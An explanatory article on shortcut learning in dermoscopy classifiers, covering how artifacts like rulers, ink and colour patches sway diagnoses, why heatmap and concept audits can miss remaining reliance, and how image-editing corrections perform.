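# Verifying that shortcut corrections in skin lesion classifiers remove reliance rather than hide it

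## What is a shortcut in a skin lesion classifier, and when has one been removed?

Dermoscopy is the examination of skin through a magnifying lens with its own light source. Immersion fluid between the lens and the skin, or polarised light, reduces surface glare so that the pigment underneath is visible. Doctors distinguish malignant from benign pigmented lesions better this way than with the unaided eye. Doctors can also attach a camera to the instrument, and clinics have collected many images with known diagnoses. Researchers were already training neural networks on such images in 1994. A classifier is usually trained to distinguish malignant lesions, most importantly melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from benign ones, most often common moles (nevi). For each image it returns a probability of malignancy between 0 and 1, and a threshold converts that probability into a diagnosis.

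Skin lesion classifiers are normally trained only on images and labels. If a ruler or an ink mark appears more often with one diagnosis than with the other, the network can learn to use it. Researchers have proposed several corrections, which are changes to the data, the training or the network meant to end this dependence. They often judge success by an audit signal, a measurement they take as evidence of what the network uses, such as a heatmap of the most influential pixels. The signal can fade while the diagnosis still depends on the ruler, so judging any correction requires a definition of dependence that does not rely on the signal.

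### Images and artifacts

Much of the research uses the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a partnership of academia and industry. In 2026 the archive held 1,203,225 images, of which 549,571 were public. Many of the public images are not dermoscopic. *IMA++* (2025), which describes a collection of lesion outlines, reports more than 120,000 public dermoscopic images. ISIC also runs competitions, and papers usually identify their data by competition year. The training set for diagnosis has 10,015 images for 2018, 25,331 for 2019 and 33,126 for 2020.

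The 2018 set is better known as HAM10000, short for "Human Against Machine with 10000 training images". Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler gathered it over 20 years from a university clinic in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland (*The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, 2018). It covers seven diagnostic classes and includes 1,113 melanomas and 6,705 nevi. Pathologists confirmed 53.3% of the diagnoses under the microscope; the rest come from follow-up, expert consensus or confocal microscopy, an imaging method that shows near-cellular detail in living skin.

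Researchers often use two smaller collections as outside tests. The Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy is teaching material for dermatologists and includes many deliberately difficult cases. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020) used 872 dermoscopic images from it and 839 ordinary clinical photographs of the same cases. Derm7pt has about 2,000 dermoscopic and clinical images in five lesion classes, according to *DERM12345* (2024). It is particularly useful because it has expert labels for the 7-point checklist, a clinical scheme that scores seven dermoscopic structures such as the pigment network. Researchers need such labels to audit a classifier in terms of clinical concepts.

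Here, an artifact is anything in a lesion image other than the lesion or skin. Bissoto and colleagues annotated seven by hand: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink markings and coloured patches. Most come from routine clinical work. The circular lens darkens the corners of the image, immersion gel leaves edges and bubbles, and clinicians use rulers to record size or draw on the skin to mark an area of interest. The patches are colour calibration charts, which appear as bright ellipses near the edge of the image.

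Some of these artifacts are very common. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) found dark corners in 9,187 (36%) of the 25,331 images in ISIC 2019, rulers in 3,445 (14%) and ink in 621 (2.5%). Artifacts also differ between collections. The Atlas images have no patches or gel borders, so a classifier that uses patches can't benefit from them there.

### From a correlation to a shortcut

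An artifact harms training only if it is more common with one diagnosis than with the other and the network uses that difference. Steinmann and colleagues formally separate these two conditions in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). A spurious correlation, between the label and a feature irrelevant to the task, is a property of the data. A shortcut exists only once a model bases its decisions on that correlation.

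Some spurious correlations hold in the world at large, while others come from how people assembled the dataset. HAM10000 contains an example of the second kind. Only 24 of the 3,954 images from the Vienna clinic's digital follow-up system (0.6%) are melanomas, compared with 342 of the 2,259 images from the Queensland practice (15%). Any visible trace of the camera therefore predicts the diagnosis, even though the camera has no bearing on the disease.

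Networks often learn such correlations even when the lesion alone would be enough to classify the image. Steinmann and colleagues give several reasons: the training objective rewards correct labels regardless of how the network reaches them, simple features are often easier to learn than complicated ones, and the irrelevant feature may be less noisy than the medical one. The last two reasons apply to a patch of saturated colour, which is very simple and has almost no noise.

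### Two cases of harm

Describing the cases requires three measures of performance. Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that the classifier flags as malignant, and specificity is the share of benign lesions that it does not flag. Both depend on the score threshold for flagging a lesion. Lowering the threshold catches more melanomas but raises more false alarms. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random malignant image gets a higher score than a random benign one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 means that every malignant image scores higher than every benign one.

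The first case concerns the coloured patches. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, retrieved 21,804 images from the ISIC archive. Patches appeared in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. The rule "a patch means benign" therefore correctly classifies every image with a patch, which is 41% of this dataset, without using the lesion.

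Nauta and colleagues trained VGG16, a standard image network, on these images and set the threshold at 0.4. Its specificity was 75.0% on the whole test set, 99.9% on the benign images with patches, and 53.7% when all images with patches were left out. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to how the network would do in a clinic that uses no patches. Nauta and colleagues point out that part of the gap may arise because patches happen to accompany lesions that are easier to recognise as benign. The greater danger is to a patient with a melanoma and a patch in the same picture, because the network missed most of the cancers when they pasted patches into malignant images.

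Ink pushes the diagnosis the other way, toward melanoma. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler, Fink and colleagues tested a network with European approval as a medical device. They photographed the same 130 lesions, 107 nevi and 23 melanomas, with and without markings from a gentian violet surgical pen. With the markings, specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%, as false alarms among the nevi rose from 17 to 58. Sensitivity rose from 95.7% to 100%, a gain of one melanoma. When the team cropped the marked images to the lesion, specificity rose to 97.2%, higher than it had been without ink.

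The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, a modest loss compared with the collapse in specificity. Ink raised the melanoma scores, and when scores rise for both nevi and melanomas, their ranking stays largely the same but many nevi cross the threshold. Comparing only the AUCs would therefore have missed most of the damage. The team suggests that ink may have been more common on melanomas in the training images. The photographs show that the network's output responds to ink, but not how the network acquired that response.

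In the follow-up study *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) superimposed six manufacturers' digital scale bars on images of the same 130 lesions. Four of the designs reduced specificity from 87.9% to between 43.9% and 0%. At 0%, the network classified every nevus as a melanoma. The other two designs had no significant effect on specificity. A network therefore does not treat all scale bars as a single feature, and a correction that works for one design may leave the response to another unchanged.

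### Presence, encoding and reliance

Three separate facts about an artifact are easily confused: that it is in the image (presence), that the network's internal activations carry information about it (encoding), and that the output depends on it (reliance). Annotators can establish presence by looking at the image. Establishing encoding or reliance requires access to the network or experiments on it, and neither follows from the correlation in the data.

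Bissoto and colleagues found only modest correlations between their seven artifacts and the diagnosis in 2,594 ISIC images. Yet the separate networks they trained to detect each artifact were highly accurate, even with 90% of the pixels covered. This makes it likely that a melanoma classifier also encodes artifacts such as rulers, since the same architecture can readily extract the information, but it doesn't prove it, because the detectors were trained for that purpose. A classifier can also rely on an artifact that is only weakly correlated with the diagnosis. In *Interpretations are useful* (2019), Rieger, Singh and colleagues found measuring devices in 13% of the cancerous and 5% of the benign ISIC images by a rough count, and reported that their networks had learned to use the difference.

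A classifier can encode the presence of a ruler without relying on it. Many classifiers end in a linear step, which multiplies the network's last layer of activations, h, by a set of weights, w, and adds a constant, b. The result, w·h + b, is a raw score that another function converts into a probability. Suppose that adding a ruler to an image changes the activations by δ. If δ is consistent enough across images, a second classifier (a probe) can detect the ruler from h, which means the ruler is encoded. But the raw score changes by w·δ, and the ruler can affect the diagnosis only through that change. For example, suppose one activation tracks the irregularity of the lesion's border and has a weight of 2, while another tracks straight lines and has a weight of 0. If the ruler changes only the second activation, the score stays the same however large the change is.

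A successful probe therefore does not prove that a classifier relies on a shortcut, and a correction may end reliance without erasing anything from the activations. Audits by concept score have a related problem. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, point out that these scores measure association, so when two concepts occur together, the score for one can reflect the other. If clinicians mostly lay rulers beside large lesions, a score for "ruler" may reflect the network's response to size. Separating the two requires changing the ruler while keeping the rest of the image fixed.

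### Measuring reliance

That comparison supplies the definition. Take n images, each in two versions that differ only in the artifact. Reliance, R, is the average size of the change in the output:

R = (1/n) Σ | p(malignant | image with artifact) − p(malignant | same image without it) |

Nauta and colleagues call this quantity mean absolute deviation and compute it separately for benign and malignant images. The signed version, S, omits the absolute value. It is positive when the artifact shifts diagnoses towards malignant on average, as ink did, and negative when it shifts them towards benign, as patches did. Four invented lesions, with and without a ruler, show why both measures are needed.

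| Lesion | Without ruler | With ruler | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.55 | +0.25 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.05 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.35 | −0.10 |

The sizes of the changes add up to 0.60, so R is 0.15. The signed changes add up to zero, so S is 0, and anyone who reported only S would conclude that the ruler does not matter. At a threshold of 0.5, the ruler changes the diagnosis of one of the four lesions, lesion A. Nauta and colleagues also report this share of flipped diagnoses, which is the figure closest to what a patient would experience.

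Almost any edit to an image moves the output slightly, so the realistic target for R in a corrected network is the shift that a neutral edit of similar size produces, which is seldom exactly zero. A test only on benign lesions that already score 0.01 would make reliance on patches look negligible, because a patch has almost no room to lower the score further. The two versions of each image must also differ only in the artifact. A digital overlay comes close to this if it does not cover the lesion, but two photographs of one lesion, taken before and after a clinician applies ink, may also differ slightly in angle, pressure or light.

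### Four outcomes of a correction

Suppose a team applies a correction to stop a skin lesion classifier from relying on rulers, and the audit signal for rulers disappears. Four different states of the network are consistent with that result.

| Outcome | Audit signal | Reliance on the ruler | Reliance on other irrelevant features | AUC on images without rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | gone | near zero | no higher than before | holds |
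| Hidden | gone | remains | any | usually holds |
| Relocated | gone | near zero | higher than before | may hold |
| Suppressed by general damage | gone | near zero | often lower too | falls |

Only the first outcome achieves the correction's purpose. With hidden reliance, a ruler still changes the diagnosis but the audit no longer detects it. This leaves the user worse off than before, because a known fault has become unknown. With relocated reliance, the paired test for rulers gives a clean result, but the network now relies on something else, perhaps dark corners or the colour cast of a camera. Images contain plenty of cues outside the lesion, since networks still diagnose well above chance when a black box covers it.

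A paired test alone would count the last row as a success. A network that returns 0.3 for every image has an R of exactly zero for every artifact, but its AUC is 0.5. Bissoto and colleagues warn against this kind of trivial solution and explain why it is hard to rule out. A biased network has an unfair advantage on test images that share its bias, so a real correction will often lower the measured accuracy too. The fair comparison uses images in which the artifact cannot help, either because it is absent or because it is equally common in both classes. If the AUC also falls on those images, the network has lost medical information along with the shortcut.

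In a milder form of the same problem, the correction only draws all probabilities closer together. R then shrinks in proportion, but the AUC stays the same because the ranking of the images does not change. Dividing the change in output by the spread of the network's outputs over ordinary images reveals this. Rahman and colleagues make a similar adjustment when they compare classifiers whose scores vary by very different amounts. The outcomes can also occur together. For example, a correction may halve the reliance on rulers, move some of it to dark corners and slightly reduce accuracy.

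## How can an audit signal vanish while the reliance remains?

Comparing a classifier's output on the same image with and without an artifact measures reliance directly. A heatmap or concept score is usually indirect, based on, for example, the slope of the output at a single image or a direction in the activations. These signals often agree with the direct comparison, so they are useful for finding shortcuts, but a correction can change one measure without changing the other.

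Judging a correction by the audit signal is nevertheless established practice. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit for medical imaging with more than 20 shortcut detectors and six corrections. The toolkit judges a correction by rerunning the same detectors. The 13 detectors that the paper benchmarks use stored activations and don't run the network on altered images. There are at least four ways this kind of signal can disappear while reliance remains, and each can be shown with a little arithmetic.

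### Zero slope at every image

Many heatmaps start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a pixel changes by a tiny amount. Let a be the opacity of a coloured patch, where 0 means no patch and 1 means a solid one. Suppose that, for a given lesion, the network's probability of "benign" is

f(a) = 3a² − 2a³

The slope of this function is 6a(1 − a).

| Opacity of the patch, a | Output, f(a) | Slope |
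|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.84 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Real images either have a patch or don't, so only the first and last rows occur. The slope is zero in both because the output rises only at half-transparent patches. A gradient audit therefore detects no reliance on the patch in any real image, even though adding the patch moves the output from 0 to 1, the largest possible change in a probability.

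The gradient is correct here. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that it reliably detects whether an output responds to sufficiently small changes. But adding a patch is a large change, and the gradient at the image with or without the patch need not predict how the output changes between the two.

Ordinary classifiers can come close to this shape without any correction, because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. If the raw score is 14a − 7, adding the patch raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.999, but the slope of the probability is only about 0.01 at either end. Heatmaps usually use the raw score instead. This avoids the problem here because the raw score's slope is 14 throughout, but it does not help if the raw score itself levels off at both ends.

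An explanation penalty, which punishes the network during training when an explanation gives weight to the artifact, can encourage this. If the penalty applies to the slope at the training images, the function above incurs no penalty and still lets the network use the patch to predict the label. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) show a similar result with a small network and two-dimensional points whose second coordinate is irrelevant. When they penalised the slope in that coordinate, the boundary between the classes became nearly vertical at every training point but curved elsewhere, so the irrelevant coordinate still affected the prediction. The boundary straightened only when they also smoothed the whole network strongly, and they prove that this smoothing is required for a simpler family of models.

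### A direction that misses the artifact

In a concept audit, the auditor examines activations instead of pixels. The auditor collects images with and without rulers and uses them to estimate a direction in a layer's activations that represents "ruler", called a concept activation vector (CAV). The auditor then calculates how fast the output rises as the activations move along the CAV, which is the dot product of the output's gradient and the CAV.

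Take a layer with two activations, h1 and h2, and a raw score of 2·h2. Adding a ruler raises both activations by 1, so the true shift is (1, 1). Suppose the estimated CAV is (1, 0), which points along h1 alone. The gradient of the score is (0, 2), so the audit and the experiment give different answers:

- Concept sensitivity: 0 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 0
- Change when someone inserts a ruler: 0 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 2

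A change of 2 is large enough to raise the probability of malignancy from 0.27 to 0.73 if the raw score was −1 without the ruler. A correction that penalises sensitivity along this CAV would have no effect, because the sensitivity is already zero.

A CAV can point the wrong way because of how auditors usually estimate it. They train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of images and use its weights as the direction. The classifier gives more weight to activations that reliably distinguish the sets, and these need not be the ones through which the artifact affects the diagnosis. Suppose h1 hardly varies between lesions (variance 0.01), while h2 also responds to lesion size and varies a lot (variance 1). If the two vary independently, the best separating weights are proportional to the shift divided by the variance, or (100, 1). The sensitivity per unit of length along this direction,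 which lies almost exactly along h1, is 0.02, compared with 1.41 along the true shift.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, describe this problem and propose using the difference between the average activations of the two sets instead. In the example, that gives (1, 1), the correct answer. They tested the method on VGG16 by inserting timestamps into ISIC 2019 images, which let them measure the true shift directly. The difference of averages matched that shift better than the usual CAV did at every convolutional layer, even though the CAV was better at telling the two sets apart. High accuracy at detecting an artifact is therefore poor evidence that a CAV points in the right direction.

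The error can be large. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) measured the cosine similarity between each CAV and the average shift, where 1 means the same direction. For VGG16 on three datasets, CAVs based on averages scored above 0.9, while those based on classifiers scored below 0.6. Heatmaps of where each CAV responds looked equally sensible for both kinds on these datasets, so inspecting them would not have revealed the difference.

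The difference of averages still includes features that tend to accompany a ruler, such as a large lesion. A single direction also describes some images badly. For example, Dreyer and colleagues note that a black timestamp on a dark background barely changes the activations.

Even an accurate direction misses some of the reliance if the later layers can use the artifact in a way that no single direction captures. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, therefore separately measures whether a probe can still detect a visual cue, how well the classifier performs, and how far its prediction remains from the one it makes without the cue.

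### Signs that cancel

Auditors often summarise concept sensitivities in a TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score, the share of concept-containing images for which the sensitivity is positive. The score counts only the direction of each effect, so a score near 0.5 doesn't show that the concept has little influence, though auditors usually read it that way. Four invented networks with four images each illustrate this.

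| Network | Sensitivity on each image | TCAV score | Average effect | Average size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.01, +0.01, −0.01, −0.01 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 |
| B | +2, +2, −2, −2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| C | +4, +4, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.5 | 1.95 | 2.05 |
| D | +0.01, +0.01, +0.01, +0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Network A barely responds to the concept and network B responds strongly, yet both have a TCAV score of 0.5. B could be a classifier in which a ruler in the image makes the prediction more malignant for large lesions and more benign for small ones. These effects cancel across the dataset, but each patient's result still depends on the ruler. C is worse because its effects add up to a strong overall push toward malignancy, which the TCAV score does not reflect. A correction that turned D into B would bring the score to its ideal value of 0.5 while making the average size of the effect 200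 times larger.

This can happen with real networks. In an experiment by Dreyer and colleagues on celebrity photographs, one correction brought the TCAV score to 0.504, close to the ideal 0.5, while the average size of the sensitivity fell only from 1.47 to 1.09. Reporting the size alongside the score would fix this problem, but not the other two. The size is still that of a slope, so it can be zero at both ends of a large change, and it still depends on a CAV that may point in the wrong direction.

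### Reliance that moves elsewhere

A paired image test on the original artifact would reveal the reliance in all three examples so far, but not when the network switches to another feature. Suppose that all the training images with a coloured patch came from one clinic, whose camera gives all its images a slight colour cast that no other images have. Let p and c be 1 when the patch and the cast are present and 0 when they are absent, and let m be the evidence from the lesion itself. The raw score for malignancy is m − p − c before the correction and m − 2c afterwards.

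| Change to the image | Effect on the score before | Effect on the score after |
|---|---|---|
| Add only the patch | −1 | 0 |
| Add only the colour cast | −1 | −2 |
| Add both | −2 | −2 |

The correction has removed all reliance on the patch. A heatmap will show no weight there, and a paired test on the patch will correctly return zero. But p and c are always equal in the training data, so the network gives every training image the same score as before and makes the same errors. It is just as likely as before to miss a melanoma photographed at this clinic.

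Nothing in the training data discourages the model from shifting its reliance from the patch to a colour cast that also accompanies benign lesions. A penalty that applies only to the patch falls to zero, while the classification loss stays the same. To find the new reliance, a team has to alter the colour cast or test on images in which it no longer accompanies benign lesions. Hidden and relocated reliance therefore need different tests, and passing a test for one doesn't rule out the other.

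Testing other features one at a time may not be enough either. Heo and colleagues work out a case with D irrelevant features, each of which matches the label perfectly in training, and one relevant feature that is slightly noisy. They train a linear model while adding random noise to the irrelevant features to reduce its reliance on them. Each irrelevant feature gets a weight of 1/(D + K), where K is larger when the relevant feature is less noisy. With D = 90 and K = 10, each irrelevant feature has a weight of 0.01, so changing one of them has almost no effect. Together, however, they have a weight of 0.9, while the relevant feature has a weight of 0.1.

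### Explanations do not determine behaviour

These examples are special cases of a general problem. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that for any classifier there is another with the same training, validation and test error whose explanations are almost entirely different. "Fairwashing" means using such explanations to make an unfair classifier look fair. They also built such classifiers for three standard image datasets. The explanations closely resembled a picture chosen in advance, while accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. They conclude that widely used explanation methods should not serve as proof of a fair and sensible decision process.

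Anders and colleagues altered the explanations on purpose, and they proved only that such classifiers exist, not that ordinary training produces them or that most clean heatmaps are misleading. The result still matters for a correction made in good faith. A clean heatmap and steady accuracy, even together, cannot establish that a network has stopped using an artifact, because a network that makes the same predictions as before can have both. Good intentions also offer less protection when the explanation is part of the training loss, because training then rewards any change that improves the explanation, whether or not the diagnosis stops depending on the artifact.

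The two classifiers in the proof agree on all realistic images, not just those in the dataset. A paired image test would therefore measure the same reliance in both, if the images with and without the artifact both look realistic.

Bilodeau and colleagues reach a related conclusion about two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Both methods take the difference between the network's output for an image and its output for a baseline, often an all-black image, and divide it among the features. They prove that two networks can receive the same share for a feature and respond to changes in it in completely different ways, so a share of zero does not mean that the output ignores the feature. An auditor who has only these shares cannot guarantee a rate of detecting reliance higher than the worst-case rate of false alarms, and random guessing could do as well.

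This is a worst case over all the networks a flexible architecture could represent, and trained networks may be better behaved. So Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, training ten networks per dataset. On images, every method they tried, including plain gradients, was close to random guessing at identifying which pixels the output was sensitive to. However, they tested single pixels and small changes in brightness. A patch changes many pixels by a large amount, so heatmaps may do better at finding one.

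They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the network many times on altered inputs. The paired image test is a simple version of this. Integrated Gradients can give the same answer if the baseline is the same image without the patch, because the attributions for the patch's pixels then add up to the difference between the network's outputs on the two images. But the auditor can calculate that difference directly from the two outputs, without Integrated Gradients.

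### Alarms without reliance

Audits can also fail in the opposite direction, by detecting a shortcut that the classifier no longer relies on. The simplest cause is that a model can encode a feature without using it. For example, a correction can set the weight on a "ruler" activation to zero but leave the activation intact, so a probe detects the ruler as easily as before.

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and measured how well a probe could recover the patient's age from the activations. Networks with similar probe errors differed widely in how much their performance varied with age. Among networks with probe errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years, those trained on data in which age and disease were unrelated had an average performance gap of 1.6% per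 decade of age, while those trained on data with a strong correlation between the two had a gap of 47%.

Their skin classifier is a less clear-cut case. It encoded age strongly and recognised acne less well in older patients, which suggests a shortcut. But the performance gap between age groups did not change systematically when Brown and colleagues strengthened or weakened the encoding of age (rank correlation −0.18, p = 0.07). With a p-value so close to the usual 0.05 threshold, a small effect remains possible. Age also has a real connection to acne, so it is not an artifact.

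Concept scores can raise false alarms for the same reasons that they miss reliance. Network D in the table above has a TCAV score of 1 but almost no response to the concept. Pahde and colleagues built a classifier that ignores a concept, and found that the usual CAV still gave it a sensitivity that depended on unrelated variation in the data. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for real artifacts in ISIC 2019 images, probes and CAVs flagged an artifact that was absent from a network's training data.

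Intervening on a network's activations is one way to test whether it uses a feature or only encodes it. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) does this with networks trained on recordings of brain activity. It removes the directions that encode a feature and checks whether performance falls more than it does after a random removal. A skin lesion team that skips this step may reject a correction that worked. It may also keep erasing information until the probe fails, and if rulers tend to accompany large lesions, it will also erase some information about lesion size.

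## Does editing the training images remove the reliance?

The most direct correction is to edit the training images so that the artifact no longer predicts the diagnosis. A team can erase the artifact wherever it occurs, or add it to images of every class. Both methods work with any network architecture, and in principle both stop the artifact from helping the network classify the training images. After erasure, the network trains on no images that contain the artifact, while after addition it trains on many.

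### How the two edits work

Erasing an artifact starts with a mask that marks its pixels. The team can then fill those pixels with one colour, crop them away, or inpaint them, using an algorithm to fill the gap with plausible skin. Cropping is simple, but the largest square that fits inside a circular field of view covers only 2/π of it, or 64%, so cropping to that square to remove dark corners discards more than a third of the visible skin. Pewton and Yap (2022), in *Dark Corner on Skin Lesion Image Dataset*, warn that the lost part may include the edge of the lesion.

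Inpainting keeps the whole field of view but depends on accurate masks. Nauta and colleagues found that the masks they borrowed for coloured patches sometimes left a rim of colour uncovered. An inpainting network could have used that colour to restore the patch, so they enlarged every mask. The artifact masks that Wegley and colleagues published for ISIC 2019 make erasure possible on a much larger scale, but hair and rulers share a mask, so anyone who wants to erase only the rulers must first separate the two.

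Adding the artifact to training images, or artifact augmentation, instead weakens its correlation with the diagnosis. If a share q of the images in a class already has the artifact and the team adds it to every image with probability p, the share becomes q + (1 − q)p. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski, 2023) reports dark frames, a category that includes dark corners, in 26% of malignant and 5% of benign ISIC images, so a frame is about five times as common in malignant images. With p = 0.5, the shares become 63% and 53%, and the ratio falls to 1.2.

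The absence of a frame, however, predicts the label as strongly after augmentation as before. The shares of images without a frame fall from 74% and 95% in the two classes to 37% and 47%, so their ratio stays at 0.78. Adding an artifact at the same rate to both classes never changes this ratio, because it shrinks both shares by the same factor. To balance the classes exactly, a team has to add the artifact more often to the class that has less of it. But then a larger share of the artifacts in that class are pasted, so any visible trace of pasting predicts the label.

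### Erasing the coloured patches

Nauta and colleagues ran the most informative test of erasure. For their first classifier, they took a VGG16 network pretrained on other photographs, froze its feature layers, and trained only the final classification layers on ISIC images, in which coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions. They then trained an inpainting network on images without patches to fill elliptical gaps, used it to replace every patch in the training set with generated skin, and trained a second classifier in the same way.

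They tested both classifiers on test images edited in two ways. In benign images with a patch, they inpainted the patch. In malignant images, they inserted a patch cut from a benign image. They discarded the malignant images in which the patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361 of 492. For each type of edit, they calculated the mean absolute deviation (R) and the share of diagnoses that flipped.

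| Test | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, specificity with patch | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Benign, specificity after inpainting the patch | 0.788 | 0.993 |
| Benign, mean absolute deviation | 0.268 | 0.044 |
| Benign, diagnoses flipped | 21.1% | 0.6% |
| Malignant, sensitivity without patch | 0.886 | 0.839 |
| Malignant, sensitivity after inserting a patch | 0.191 | 0.512 |
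| Malignant, mean absolute deviation | 0.462 | 0.206 |
| Malignant, diagnoses flipped | 69.5% | 33.5% |

The correction greatly reduced the classifier's reliance on patches but did not remove it, although it appeared to work almost perfectly on the benign images. Of the 361 cancers, the retrained classifier recognised about 303 without a patch and only about 185 with one, so with a patch it missed more than a third of the cancers it would otherwise have found. The original classifier's count fell much further, from about 320 to 69.

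Ordinary performance figures did not show this. On the full test set, retraining changed sensitivity from 0.902 to 0.868 and specificity from 0.750 to 0.775. That test set contains no malignant images with a patch, so it can't be used to measure how a patch affects the diagnosis of a cancer.

### Why the two directions disagree

Part of the difference arises because benign lesions that already have a malignancy probability near zero have little room to drop further. If a patch lowers the raw score (the logit) by 1 in every image, a lesion with a probability of 0.05 drops by 0.03 to 0.02, while one at 0.60 drops by 0.24 to 0.36.

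This cannot be the whole explanation. If the patch always lowered the malignancy probability, removing it would raise the probability in nearly all the benign images, as it did in 99.7% of them for the original classifier. For the retrained classifier, the probability rose in only 40.4%. A likely reason is that the removal test replaces the patch with generated skin. Generated skin appeared only in benign images during retraining, so it may lower the probability while the loss of the patch raises it. Inserting a patch into a malignant image adds no generated skin, so nothing offsets the patch's effect.

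Nauta and colleagues checked whether the inserted patches had lowered the probabilities by covering something important, by inpainting exactly the area that each patch had covered. The probabilities stayed much closer to those for the untouched images, so the patches themselves caused the drop. The inpainting also serves as the neutral edit needed to measure reliance fairly.

Their preferred explanation is that patches had become unfamiliar. The retrained classifier had never seen one, and networks often respond unreliably to input unlike their training data. Such responses need not scatter in both directions, because an unfamiliar object can push every score the same way if it happens to activate features that count towards one diagnosis. This could explain why the inserted patches lowered the malignancy probability in 93.4% of the images. Patches are bright and evenly coloured, and the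 classifier may have learned from the lesions themselves that brightness and even colour suggest a benign lesion.

Remnants of patches in the training images are another possible cause. Even with enlarged masks, some colour may have survived at the edges, always beside a benign lesion, and the classifier could have learned a weaker form of the old shortcut from it. Retraining without any of the images that once had patches would distinguish the two explanations. If inserted patches still lowered the scores after that, remnants could not be the cause.

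The classifier relies on patches whether the cause is unfamiliarity or a learned shortcut, and a missed melanoma is equally harmful to the patient in either case. The cause does affect how to repair the classifier.

### Never seeing an artifact and learning to ignore it

The mathematics of training shows why erasure gives no protection here. In the final layer of a classifier, training adjusts the weight w on an activation h in proportion to the average of

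(p − y) · h

where p is the predicted probability of malignancy and y is 1 for malignant images and 0 for benign ones. Suppose that h responds only to coloured patches. If no training image has a patch, h is always zero, the average is zero, and w keeps whatever value it had at the start. Nothing pushes it towards zero.

Now suppose that half the images in each class have a patch and w is negative, so that patches lower the predicted probability. In those images p is too low on average, so the average of (p − y) · h is negative and training raises w. This continues until patches no longer shift the predictions. Learning to ignore an artifact therefore requires examples of it in both classes. Real activations respond to many things at once, so if patches are erased from the training images, the network's response to a patch is a by-product of what it learned from lesions.

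Dark corners can mislead a network even when its training images contain none. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023; later published as *Dermoscopic dark corner artifacts removal*, 2024) trained a network from scratch on 5,512 images without dark corners, half of them melanomas. They tested it on 4,124 images with dark corners, also half melanomas. Where the corners covered at least half the image, sensitivity was 0.99 and specificity 0.01, so the network called nearly every lesion a melanoma. It could not have learned to link dark corners with melanoma during training, and the researchers suggest that it treated the dark area like the dark pigment of a melanoma.

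### Adding artifacts to both classes

Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues separately tested augmentation with dark frames and with rulers. During training, they pasted one of six frames onto random images, rotating and scaling it at random. They kept five other frames for testing, so a network couldn't succeed by memorising the training frames. They copied ruler pixels from one image to another using 411 masks. They trained three architectures with insertion probabilities from 0 to 1 and counted how many of about 7,500 test predictions switched when they inserted the frame or ruler.

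For each network, the table compares training without added frames to the setting with the fewest switches. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of malignant predictions that are correct.

| Network | Predictions switched by a frame | Switches towards malignant | F1 without inserted frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 25.6% → 0.7% | 99% → 40% | 88.2% → 88.2% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 6.7% → 2.5% | 95% → 92% | 86.6% → 83.2% |
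| Vision Transformer | 66.6% → 1.2% | 100% → 39% | 88.9% → 90.3% |

In DenseNet121 and the Vision Transformer, a frame now switches predictions in both directions in fairly similar proportions, as we would expect if most of the remaining effect came from the disturbance that any edit causes. In EfficientNet-B2, 92% of the remaining switches still go from benign to malignant, so a frame still pushes this network toward a malignant prediction, though less strongly than before.

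The method worked less well for rulers. The best settings roughly halved the switches in DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B2, from about 2% to 1%. The Vision Transformer's switches fell from 2.5% to about 0.5%, but its F1 on images without inserted rulers dropped from 88.9% to about 80%, and its switches rose to 3.9% when the insertion probability was 0.75. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Choosing the best setting from the test results also overstates the method's benefit.

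In the ruler test, most of the predictions that switched went from malignant to benign, even though rulers were somewhat more common in the malignant images (29% against 21%). How often an artifact appears in each class therefore does not reliably predict which way a network will respond to it. Some pasted rulers may also have covered part of the lesion, which the inpainting control of Nauta and colleagues would have revealed.

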